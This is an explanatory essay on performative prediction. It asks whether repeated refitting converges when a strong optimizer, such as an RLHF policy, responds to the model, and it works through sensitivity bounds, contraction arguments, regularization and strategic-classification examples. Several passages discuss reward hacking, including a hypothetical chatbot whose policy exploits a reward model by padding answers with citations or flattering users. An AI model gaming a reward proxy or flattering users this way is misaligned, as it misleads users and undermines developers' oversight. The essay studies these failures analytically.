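# Whether capable optimizers violate the sensitivity bounds that refitting convergence requires

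## What is repeated refitting, and why might a strong optimizer upset it?

Repeated refitting means training a model, deploying it, collecting data while it is in use, training a replacement on those data, and repeating the process. Papers on the subject call it retraining or repeated risk minimization, where "risk" is the average numerical penalty (the loss) for wrong predictions. If the model had no effect on the data, every refit would produce the same result apart from sampling noise. Problems arise when the model changes the data. A navigation service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip shows it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it.

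Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount how Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that some forecast will still come true after publication, provided that the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, both running from 0 to 1, a continuous curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast. If the public's reaction jumps, the curve can miss the diagonal, in which case no published forecast comes true.

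### A lender and a reward model

The machine-learning version of the problem comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). One of its examples is a bank that scores loan applicants by their predicted chance of default. Applicants want a good score, and they can change some of the features the bank uses, such as the number of credit lines they hold, but not others, such as their age. Changing a feature takes effort, so each applicant makes changes only until further ones aren't worth the effort. In the simulation, these changes don't affect whether the applicant repays. Once applicants have adjusted to the model, the bank is using a model fitted to data from before they adjusted. It refits on the new applications, the applicants adjust to the new score, and the bank refits again.

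*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an AI example of repeated refitting. A policy, the network that acts, plays a game or moves a simulated robot. People watch pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn a high predicted reward. As the policy changes, people compare clips of its new behaviour, and the reward model learns from those comparisons too. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of training, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, though nobody had written a scoring rule for them.

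The same terms describe both loops. The *responder* is whoever or whatever reacts to the deployed model, here the applicants or the policy. The *proxy* is the measurable score that the responder pursues in place of what its designers want, so here it is the refitted model itself. The *distribution map* takes a model's parameters, θ, and returns the distribution of data that appears when that model is deployed. For the bank, the data are the applications and repayments that a given scoring rule brings in. For the reward model, they are the outputs of a policy trained against it and people's judgments of those outputs.

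Repeated refitting matches the AI case only loosely in places. Christiano and colleagues trained both networks at the same time and kept old comparisons in the pool, whereas textbook refitting alternates between deploying a model and refitting it on only the latest data. The framework also requires that deploying the same model twice produce the same data, and a policy that carries over tricks from earlier rounds does not quite meet that requirement. The larger difference is how strongly each can respond to the model. A loan applicant has little time and a few credit cards to work with, while a policy gets as many training steps as its developer will pay for.

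### Stable is not the same as best

A *stable point* is a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces, so refitting returns the same model. A *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest loss after accounting for its own effect on the data. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to distinguish the two.

A feature X takes the value +1 or −1, and the model predicts the chance of heads as ½ + θX, where θ, its only parameter, is the tilt it attributes to the feature. The true chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the tilt the coin would have if θ were 0 and ε is the extra tilt it gains for each unit of θ in the deployed model. The loss is squared error.

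When θ is deployed, the coin's actual tilt is μ + εθ, so the best fit to the resulting data is μ + εθ, which becomes the new θ. If μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and θ starts at 0, successive refits give 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable point of 0.25. In general, the stable point is μ/(1−ε), the solution to θ = μ + εθ.

Somebody who knew that the coin reacts would choose a different θ. The average loss from deploying θ, reaction included, is ¼ − 2μθ + (1−2ε)θ². Its minimum is at θ = μ/(1−2ε), which is one third here, and the loss there is about 0.183, against 0.188 at the stable point. When X is +1, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 75%, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and heads come up 77% of the time. This exaggeration lowers the loss because it makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner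 call this kind of success steering, as opposed to learning. "Optimum" here means the lowest loss for whoever owns the model, which may not benefit anyone else.

### The dispute

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this happens in AI training when strong optimization pushes a policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

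*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them and is never updated. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. In the paper's example, the owner of a recommender system values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but scores the system only on the first two. As the system optimizes that score, true utility rises, levels off, and then falls below where it began. The same happens if the score uses any other pair of attributes. The general theorem is that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy makes true utility arbitrarily low under two conditions. Going far enough in any direction must make the world infeasible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must have a long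 way to fall.

That theorem describes a stylized world, but trained models show the same pattern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowers the score under a better one. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with the much simpler method of drawing many samples and keeping the top-scoring one.

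An optimist might reply that developers keep updating the proxy. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, the resulting agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies repeated endlessly. They concluded that people have to give feedback throughout training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, each stretch of optimization raises true utility if the person keeps rewriting the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most at that moment. For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimization decreases over successive rounds of retraining, though the gains begin to level off after three. The optimist can also cite a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which shows that refitting converges to a single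 stable point if the loss is well behaved and the data shift only a little when the model changes a little.

The objector replies that this last condition can fail, and Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which it does. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is ½ or more, and 1 whenever it is lower. Refitting then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable point exists, because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at ½, leaving a break in the curve that Simon's diagram draws as continuous.

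A strong optimizer can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the data. Suppose a reward model overrates two bad habits in a chatbot: padding answers with impressive citations, which scores 0.90, and flattering the user, which scores 0.89. A weakly optimized policy does some of each, so if a refit lowers the citation score by 0.02, the mixture changes slightly. A policy that always finds the top-scoring output switches entirely from citations to flattery. The refit was also unlikely to correct the flattery score, because the old policy never produced any flattery for people to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that a reward model has to stay reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization will reach, and that fitting the existing labels well does not ensure this.

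Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee, which supports the optimistic view, has the same weakness. It holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the interval between corrections and is "efficient", meaning that it never gives up one valued thing without getting as much as possible of another. Without the efficiency condition, the plan with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the robot off at once. Both sides can therefore cite the same paper, and they disagree mostly about the empirical question of how fast and how abruptly real optimizers move.

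A strong optimizer is not guaranteed to produce small, smooth shifts, but it may still produce them, and refitting may converge even if it doesn't. Perdomo and colleagues show that refitting can fail to converge when any one of their conditions is dropped, but their examples are constructed worst cases. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that suitably regularized refitting, with an added penalty on large predictions, converges even when the model influences outcomes very strongly, as long as some part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Its main results require the best-fitting prediction to be an affine function of the deployed one (roughly, a straight-line relationship), and the flip between 0 and 1 does not meet that requirement. Hardt also allows deployment to change how often each input appears, however drastically, as long as none vanishes from the data.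 That supports the optimist's case, but the chatbot that only flatters comes close to making every other kind of answer vanish.

### Three questions that run together

Refitting can converge to a bad model, so a proof of convergence doesn't show that the result is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which refitting converges to the worst model available. The data sit at a single point, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With β and γ both set to 1, ε at 0.75, and θ confined between −1 and 1, each refit multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting at θ = 1, the sequence runs 1, 0.75, 0.56 and on towards 0, as the theorem guarantees. Each refit is the best possible fit to the previous data, but the loss from deploying θ is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and on towards 0, the highest value it can take.

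Perdomo and colleagues proved a bound on the distance between stable points and optima, and it is tight when the data change little in response to the model. Miller and colleagues point out that in their example the bound is too loose to exclude anything. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The comparison fits reward models well. If a reward model underrates some excellent kind of answer, the policy trained against it never gives that answer, so nobody judges it and no refit corrects the mistake. The loop has converged, and the reward model accurately predicts people's verdicts on everything it is shown, but the outputs are still mediocre.

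Some researchers nonetheless prefer stability as a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, mentions that stability is easier to certify than optimality and can be reached by retraining alone. Checking for stability involves collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether the new model does any better on those data. Certifying an optimum would require knowing how the data would have changed under models that nobody deployed.

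Convergence may not be necessary. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that a random mixture of successive models can be stable on average with no restriction on how the responder reacts, even where no single stable model exists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also doesn't require the proxy to converge, only that it be rewritten in time. How much a cycling loop matters probably depends on what the model is for. A lender can average its losses over ten years of changing scores, provided that no single year ruins it. But a developer who stops refitting and releases the current policy gets whichever exploit the loop had reached.

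## What does the convergence theorem require?

The theorem behind the optimist's case, Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues, puts one condition on the responder and two on the loss. The condition on the responder limits how far the data can move when the model changes. Take any two models, θ and θ′, deploy each, and compare the data that result. The distribution map D is *ε-sensitive* if, for every such pair,

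W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W₁ is the average distance the sand travels when one pile is turned into the other with as little movement as possible. In the lending example, an applicant shifts each changeable feature by −ε times the weight the bank gives it, so a change of model moves every applicant by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. Here ε is larger when features are easier to change. The inequality has to hold for every pair of models, so ε is a worst case. Two nearly identical models that bring in very different data raise it, even if refitting never goes near either.

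Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on a data point z, and ∇ℓ for its gradient with respect to the parameters, which measures how hard that data point pulls on the model and in which direction. The loss is *β-jointly smooth* if the pull changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data point:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

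It is *γ-strongly convex* if

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

Without the last term, this condition is ordinary convexity, meaning the loss curve never falls below its tangents. The last term makes the curve rise away from each tangent at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ, so the loss has a single lowest point and rises at least that fast in every direction from it.

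Now let G(θ) be the model that a refit produces after θ has been deployed. Under these conditions,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

The ratio εβ/γ is the *contraction factor*, ρ. If ρ is below 1, meaning ε is below γ/β, refitting converges from any starting point to a single stable point. After t rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance, so getting within δ of it takes at most log(starting distance/δ)/(1 − ρ) rounds. According to *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), this rate is within a factor of two of the best possible for a class of methods called affine risk minimizers.

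The conditions can be relaxed slightly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's shorter proof uses only the part of the smoothness condition that concerns the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that only the average loss needs to be strongly convex, so the losses on a few data points need not be if the others compensate. Neural networks generally fail even this weaker condition, because their training loss is not convex in the parameters.

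If β measures smoothness in the data, ρ also doesn't depend on units. Recording incomes in cents instead of dollars multiplies ε by 100 and divides β by 100. So a sensitivity of 0.5 or 50 can't be interpreted without knowing what loss the developer is minimizing.

### Why refits draw together

Suppose a bank deploys model θ in one town and model φ in an identical town. It then refits each model on data from its town, getting G(θ) and G(φ), which lie a distance d apart. The proof compares two estimates of the slope of the first town's average loss at the second town's refit, G(φ).

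The first town's loss is lowest at G(θ), and G(φ) is a distance d away, so by strong convexity the loss at G(φ) slopes down towards G(θ) with a steepness of at least γd.

The upper estimate comes from the data. G(φ) is the best fit to the second town's data, so the slope at G(φ) is zero on that data. (If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range, the slope may not be zero, but no permitted direction leads downhill, which is enough.) Any slope at G(φ) on the first town's data therefore comes from the difference between the towns' data. Sensitivity limits that difference to an average distance of ε‖θ − φ‖, and by smoothness each unit of distance changes the slope by at most β. This step uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which bounds how much an average can change when the distribution moves by a given W₁ distance.

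Combining the estimates gives γd ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖, and dividing by γ gives the inequality in the theorem. The bound on the distance between the two refits is smaller when the loss has more curvature and the responder is less sensitive.

Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that repeated refitting converges to a unique fixed point. If the first refit moves the model by a distance s, the next moves it by at most ρs, the one after by at most ρ²s, and so on. These steps add up to at most s/(1 − ρ), so the sequence converges to a point, and refitting leaves that point unchanged. There can't be two such points, since refitting would have to leave both in place while also bringing them closer together.

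The same sum shows that the remaining distance to the stable point can be as much as 1/(1 − ρ) times the next step. That is twice the step at ρ = 0.5 and a hundred times the step at ρ = 0.99. When ρ is close to 1, a developer whose refits have almost stopped changing may therefore still be far from the stable point.

### The same loop at three sensitivities

An example that Perdomo and colleagues use can be worked by hand. Let the loss be ½(θ − z)², and let every data point equal 1 + εθ when θ is deployed. The gradient is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1 and ρ is simply ε. The best fit to a single repeated value is that value, so each refit turns θ into 1 + εθ. Starting from θ = 0:

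| ε | First five refits | Tenth refit | Stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10 | 6.51 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13, 13.19 | 113.3 | −2 |

At ε = 0.5, the distance to the stable point halves each round, and seven refits remove 99% of it. At ε = 0.9, that takes 44 refits. The same slowdown appears in later work. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) still assumes ρ < 1, and the number of rounds it allows for the model to settle grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ). For a developer who can run only four or five rounds of data collection, ε = 0.9 may be little better than ε = 1.

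At ε = 1.5 there is still a stable point at −2, where the loss is zero because deploying −2 produces data equal to −2. But from any other start, each refit multiplies the distance from −2 by 1.5, so a start at −2.1 diverges toward negative infinity. At ε = 1 there is no stable point, and the refits are 1, 2, 3 and so on.

If the data respond in the opposite direction, as 1 − εθ, the contraction factor is the same but the refits oscillate. At ε = 1.5 they are 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, overshooting further each time. This is closer to the worry about AI that correcting one exploit sends the optimizer to another.

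Real parameters usually have limits, and these can make refitting converge even above the bound. If θ is confined to the range from −10 to 10 and the outcome is again 1 + 1.5θ, refits starting from 0 climb to 10 and stay there, only because θ can go no higher. The outcome at that point is 16, and the loss is 18. There are now three stable points, at −10, −2 and 10. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists whenever the parameters range over a closed and bounded set, the loss is convex and continuous, and ε is finite, however large. Above the bound, though, there is no guarantee that only one stable point exists or that refitting will reach it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one by any method can then be computationally hard.

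### In what sense are the conditions necessary?

Perdomo and colleagues call their conditions necessary and sufficient, where "necessary" means that dropping any one of them makes refitting fail on some problems, but not all. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* states more carefully that refitting is not guaranteed to converge unless all the conditions hold.

Their Proposition 3.6 gives an example of refitting failing to converge in each case. The linear example above covers a responder with ε at or over γ/β. The example without strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. If the bank deploys θ = 0.3, the outcome is positive, and the loss on those data is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the next refit gives 1, and the one after that gives −1 again. Zero is a stable point, but refitting never reaches it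 from anywhere else.

This happens for every ε above 0. At ε = 0.001, the outcome moves only between −0.001 and 0.001, but the model still swings across its entire range. This is because the loss is linear, so even the slightest slope puts its minimum at one end of the range. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, in general, each refit has to improve the fit by more than the resulting shift worsens it, and that the harm from the shift can grow with the square of the change in parameters. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee an improvement that large.

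Refitting can also fail to converge when the loss is not smooth. Perdomo and colleagues use the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², with C very large and y again equal to εθ. This loss is strongly convex, but its slope changes abruptly where yθ = −1. With ε = 0.1, refitting from θ = 2 gives −5, then 2, then −5 again. The responder is again mild, and refitting causes the jumps. Attributing an unstable loop to a capable optimizer therefore requires ruling out the fitting procedure as the cause.

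In their Example 3.4, the earlier case where the outcome jumps when the prediction reaches ½, the responder does cause refitting's failure to settle. The loss is squared error, which is smooth and strongly convex. But raising the deployed prediction from 0.499 to 0.5 moves the outcome by 1 for a parameter change of 0.001, a ratio of 1,000. Closer pairs raise the ratio without limit, so no finite ε bounds the sensitivity. Every prediction that refitting deploys is also wrong by a full unit, which gives the maximum possible loss of 1, while leaving the prediction at ½ would give a loss of only ¼.

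Thresholds like this are common where people act on predictions. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff below which the school steps in to help. If students' scores are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, and the distribution for the whole population changes gradually. But if many students have nearly the same score, a small change can move them all across together, and the distribution jumps too.

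Loops that break the bound but still converge are just as easy to build. Suppose applicants react to the bank's model by changing their email addresses, and the loss depends on income in the usual way but ignores email addresses. The data shift enormously, so ε and ρ are huge, but the loop converges after one refit because the data that affect the loss haven't changed.

A less trivial case has two parameters. Raising the deployed value of B by one unit raises the refitted value of A by 4, and raising A by one unit raises the refitted value of B by 0.1. With squared error, ρ is 4, and some pairs of models move four times further apart in a single round. But every difference is multiplied by 0.4 over two rounds, so the loop converges. Hardt shows that when responses are linear, as here, and there are finitely many parameters, refitting converges from every start if and only if all the eigenvalues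 of the matrix that maps the deployed model to its refit are smaller than 1 in absolute value. In this case they are about ±0.63. The contraction factor measures the worst single round, so it can be a poor predictor of whether repeated refitting converges. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, too, a gradient-descent version of refitting converged at small values of ε, even though none of the values tried met the bound for that version.

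Evidence that a capable optimizer has a ρ above 1 would mean that the theorem can't be used to prove that refitting converges. It wouldn't show that the loop cycles or diverges. Showing either would require knowing more about how the optimizer responds to refitting, such as whether it alternates between the same few exploits.

The theorem also assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution of data at every round. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the original limit, because sampling error can disturb the data by as much as the model does. The number of samples needed per round grows roughly as (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where δ is the accuracy wanted and m is the number of dimensions in a data point. With ten dimensions, halving δ multiplies the number of samples needed by about a thousand. Under these conditions, the refits enter a small region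 around the stable point and, with high probability, stay near it.

### How far is the stable point from the best model?

Strong convexity also limits how bad a stable point can be. Suppose the loss changes by at most L_z for each unit of change in the data. Theorem 4.3 of Perdomo and colleagues then puts every stable point within

2L_zε/γ

of every performative optimum. Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, notes that in general the two can be arbitrarily far apart.

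Let d be the distance between a stable point and an optimum. The stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, and strong convexity makes the optimum's loss on that data higher by at least (γ/2)d². Because the optimum has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it produces, its own effect on the data must lower its loss by at least that much. But switching from one model to the other moves the data by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most L_zεd. So (γ/2)d² ≤ L_zεd, which gives d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

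This argument doesn't require ρ to be below 1. The bound loosens steadily as ε grows, with no threshold at which it fails, until it allows almost any gap. In the biased coin example, with the values used earlier and ε = 0.2, the stable point and optimum are 0.08 apart. For parameters between 0 and 1, L_z and γ are both 2, so the theorem allows a gap of 0.4. If ε rises to 0.29, the actual gap grows to 0.19 and the allowed gap to 0.58, which is over half the range. The bound is this loose even though refitting would still converge quickly in both cases.

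The guarantee for the loss weakens faster as ε grows. If the loss also changes by at most L_θ for each unit of change in the parameters, the stable model's loss exceeds the optimal one by at most 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, which includes an ε² term. A stronger optimizer, if it raises ε, therefore weakens the optimist's guarantee even while the loop still converges.

### What regularization buys

A developer can't easily change the responder, but can change the loss. The standard way is to add a penalty, (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², for moving the parameters away from some reference value θ₀. This raises γ by α. The penalty doesn't involve the data, so smoothness in the data stays the same, and the contraction factor falls to εβ/(γ + α). For any finite ε, a large enough α brings this factor below 1. The penalty also fixes the linear loss that flipped between −1 and 1, by adding the curvature it lacked.

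Regularization can make refitting converge, but it also moves the stable point. In the runaway example, the data equal 1 + 1.5θ, and adding a penalty of ½θ² sets α to 1. Each refit is then (1 + 1.5θ)/2, the contraction factor is 0.75, and the models run 0, 0.5, 0.88, 1.16 and on towards 2. When the developer deploys 2, the outcome is 4, so refitting has settled on a model that predicts half the outcome. The perfect model at −2 is no longer a stable point. Anagnostides and colleagues call extra regularization potentially "destructive" because it can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

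Hardt shows that the damage is reversible when the response is a straight line. In the example, the first refit moves the model by 0.5 and the second by 0.375, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying that ratio by 1 + α gives the true feedback strength, 1.5, from which the developer can calculate the original stable point, −2, without waiting for the refits to converge. The method requires that the response stay the same from round to round and that the feedback strength differ from 1, where there is no stable point to recover. An optimizer that jumps between exploits does not respond in a straight line, so the developer cannot extrapolate from its responses this way.

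Perdomo and colleagues bound the excess loss from refitting without assuming linearity. For a convex loss on a bounded set of models, with ε below 1, they choose a penalty that makes refitting converge to a model whose loss exceeds the optimum by at most an amount of order √ε/(1 − ε). This bound is small when the response is weak and grows without limit as ε approaches 1.

Mixing in data that the model can't influence has a similar effect. Lee and Zrnic show that if a fixed share of each round's data comes from such a source, the contraction factor shrinks by that share. With ε = 1.5 in the linear example, making 40% of the data independent of the model lowers the factor to 0.9. For a reward model, this data could be a permanent set of human comparisons that the policy didn't help produce.

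Both methods make each refit respond less to new data, which can leave a permanent error. In the threshold example, adding a penalty of 1.5θ² to the squared error makes a refit on outcomes of 1 give 0.4 instead of 1. Since 0.4 is below the threshold, the outcome stays at 1 and the next refit gives 0.4 again. The alternation stops, although the theorem still doesn't apply, but the prediction is wrong by 0.6 in every round and refitting will never correct it. A heavily penalized reward model could settle in the same way. People would mark down an exploit in every round, but the penalty would keep the model from lowering the exploit's score far enough to make the policy stop using it.

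## When do strategic people produce sudden shifts?

How abruptly people react to a model depends a good deal on how its owner uses the output. If a bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, every small improvement in an applicant's score earns a slightly lower rate. If it lends only to applicants above a cutoff, an improvement that falls short of the cutoff brings no benefit, so applicants have a reason either to go all the way or to stay where they are.

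*Strategic classification* is the study of people who change their features to get a better decision from a model. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects. The other, Contestant, knows the rule and can then change their features at a cost. Jury tries to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything. In the paper's example, students from homes with many books do better at school, so an admissions office could use the number of books as a predictor, but parents who found out could fill an attic with unread books.

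### When every improvement pays

The credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues rewards every improvement. An applicant with features x who faces a model θ chooses new features x′ to maximize

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

The first term rewards a lower predicted chance of default, and the second is a penalty that grows with the square of the change. At the best x′, the gain from a further small change equals the added penalty. That gives x′ − x = −εθ, so every applicant moves by the same amount in the same direction, wherever they started. If ε is 2 and a refit lowers the weight on credit lines from 0.5 to 0.4, each applicant's shift goes from −1 to −0.8, so the whole distribution moves by 0.2 and keeps its shape.

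*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* defines the cost of manipulation as c‖x′ − x‖² and derives a shift of θ/(2c), so halving c doubles the sensitivity.

A smooth response can still be too strong for refitting to converge. In the simulation, applicants could change three of their ten features: how much of their credit they used, how many open credit lines they had, and how many real estate loans. Refitting converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with two features, the refits oscillated at large ε. The applicants' behaviour did not jump in any of these runs.

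### When only the cutoff pays

In Hardt and colleagues' game, acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a rejected Contestant gains 2 by becoming accepted. A Contestant the rule already accepts changes nothing. A rejected Contestant finds the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, makes it if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing.

Suppose a book costs 0.1, so a household will buy up to 19 to get a child admitted, and the district has 1,000 households, with ten owning each number of books from 1 to 100. If the school requires 51 books, households with 32 buy 19 more and households with 31 buy none.

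People who write about this setting use "discontinuity" for three things. One is a jump in an individual's choice. If the school raises its demand from 51 to 52, a household with 32 books goes from buying 19 to buying none.

Strategic behavior can also create a pile-up in the distribution. With the cutoff at 51, the 190 households that started with 32 to 50 books all end up with exactly 51, joining the ten already there and leaving a gap from 32 to 50. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove that such a break is unavoidable when people know the rule perfectly and always choose what is best for them. Under their Proposition 1, if a cutoff changes such people's features at all, the resulting distribution can't be continuous, whatever the costs, as long as larger changes cost more. The break remains even if costs vary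 from person to person, because that affects who moves but not where they end up. People who settle for a nearly best choice may overshoot the cutoff and blur the pile, but none of them stops just short of it, so the gap remains.

The convergence theorem instead requires a limit on how far the whole distribution moves when the model changes, and a distribution can have a large spike and still move slowly. When the school raises its cutoff from 51 to 52 books, the ten households that started with 32 books give up and end with 19 fewer each than before. Another 190 households buy one more book each. These changes total 380 books across 1,000 households, an average shift of 0.38 for a change of 1 in the cutoff. Each household that gives up makes a large jump, but only a few are so close to the limit of what they can afford that the higher cutoff makes them give up.

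The map jumps if everyone starts in the same place. If all 1,000 households had 32 books, each would buy 19 if the school asked for 51 and none if it asked for 52. With a continuous quantity such as income, an arbitrarily small rise in the cutoff could cause such a jump, so no finite ε would bound the map's sensitivity. The alternating 0-and-1 example of Perdomo and colleagues fails in the same way. A single AI policy may be closer to this case than to a district of varied households, since one training run determines its behavior everywhere.

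A spread-out population is usually enough to prevent this, but not always. In Example 6 of Jagadeesan and colleagues, starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, acceptance is worth 1, and moving from x to y costs |x² − y²|. With the cutoff at 1, everyone can afford to reach it. With the cutoff at 1.01, anyone who starts below about 0.14 gives up, and the distribution shifts by about 14 times the change in the cutoff. If the cutoff rises by only 0.0001, the shift is about 141 times as large as the rise. The ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, so the map has no finite ε. The shift itself still shrinks to nothing, which makes the map infinitely steep at that point rather than broken. (The paper states the example for cutoffs between 0 and 1, but its proof uses cutoffs just above 1. Below 1 everybody can afford to move, and the steepness disappears.)

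Suppose the effort needed to raise a score is the square of the new score minus the square of the old one. Squares of small numbers are nearly equal, so reaching a score of 1 takes 1 unit of effort from a start of 0 and 0.98 from a start of 0.14. People whose scores differ noticeably can therefore give up at almost the same cutoff. Sudden shifts seem to depend on how tightly people are bunched in the effort they need to reach the cutoff, which a histogram of their scores may not show.

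### A mild response with no stable point

A finite ε does not guarantee a stable point either, if the loss is unsuitable. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for 0–1 loss, which counts wrong decisions, in a population where some people game a cutoff perfectly and the rest never change anything.

Suppose a child deserves a place at the school if the household originally had more than 50 books, and one household in ten at each level never buys any. The school starts by requiring 51. Of the households that then show exactly 51 books, 171 are undeserving ones that bought books to qualify, and only ten are deserving. The best rule for these data requires 52 books, which excludes all 181 households. Households then buy enough books to cluster at 52, and the next refit raises the requirement to 53.

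Each increase in the cutoff also shuts out more deserving households. When the cutoff reaches 60, raising it to 61 would wrongly reject 100 households, while lowering it to 51 would wrongly accept 90. The refit therefore lowers it to 51, and the climb starts again. Throughout, a one-book change in the cutoff changes households' book counts by only about a third of a book on average. The sudden drop comes from the refit, because the error count it minimizes is neither smooth nor convex.

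The school would do much better if it demanded 70 books and kept that rule. Only households that started with at least 51 can afford to reach 70, so the school would accept nobody undeserving. Its only mistakes would be rejecting 19 deserving households that have fewer than 70 books and refuse to buy more. The rules in the cycle make between 99 and 171 mistakes on the data they produce. But if the school refits after demanding 70, it sees that every household with more than 50 books is deserving, including the 19 it rejected, and goes back to demanding 51.

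Refitting could settle at 60 if every household bought books whenever doing so was worthwhile, and would stay at 51 if none did. Proposition 2 of Jagadeesan and colleagues shows that any mixture of the two leaves no stable point, given some conditions on how merit varies with the score. In their simulation of 100,000 people, refitting oscillated substantially even when almost everyone was a perfect gamer. They take this as a reason to distrust the perfect-gamer model as a guide to real loops, since its conclusion reverses when a few people behave differently.

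### People who misjudge the rule

In their alternative model, *noisy response*, each person sees the rule with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and chooses the best response to the rule as they see it. Some people aim too high and put in more effort than they needed to, while others aim too low and are rejected despite their effort. Nobody knowingly puts in more effort than acceptance is worth.

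In the extreme district described earlier, all 1,000 households have 32 books. If their errors about the cutoff have a standard deviation of 5 books, about 8% of households give up when the school raises its demand from 51 to 52, because they now think the goal is out of reach. Without these errors, all of them would give up at once. Households also no longer pile up at the cutoff, because they aim at different numbers.

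Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, however tightly the population is bunched, the share of the distribution that changes is at most 1/(2σ) times the change in the model. For a one-book change in the district, this limit is 10%, and the actual share is 8%. As σ shrinks, the limit rises without bound and the responders approach perfect gamers. The noise has much the same effect as the randomness of softmax responders, who choose better options more often but don't always choose the best.

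Noise restores stable points, at least locally, meaning that some rule exists that small adjustments would not improve on its own data. Such a rule still exists when some people never respond. In the simulation, noise with a variance of 0.1 also reduced the large oscillations. For smooth, strongly convex losses, Jagadeesan and colleagues say that convergence of refitting follows readily from the limit on the shift. But a finite ε can still exceed the theorem's limit, so refitting may fail if people make only small errors.

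Assuming perfect gamers when people are really noisy also hurts the people being judged. In a one-dimensional setting, Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the best rule for perfect gamers with the best rules for a broad class of other responders, none of whom spend more than acceptance is worth. The rule for perfect gamers has the highest cutoff, so deserving people must spend the most to get in. At the school, the cutoff would be 70 books, and a deserving household with 51 would have to buy another 19.

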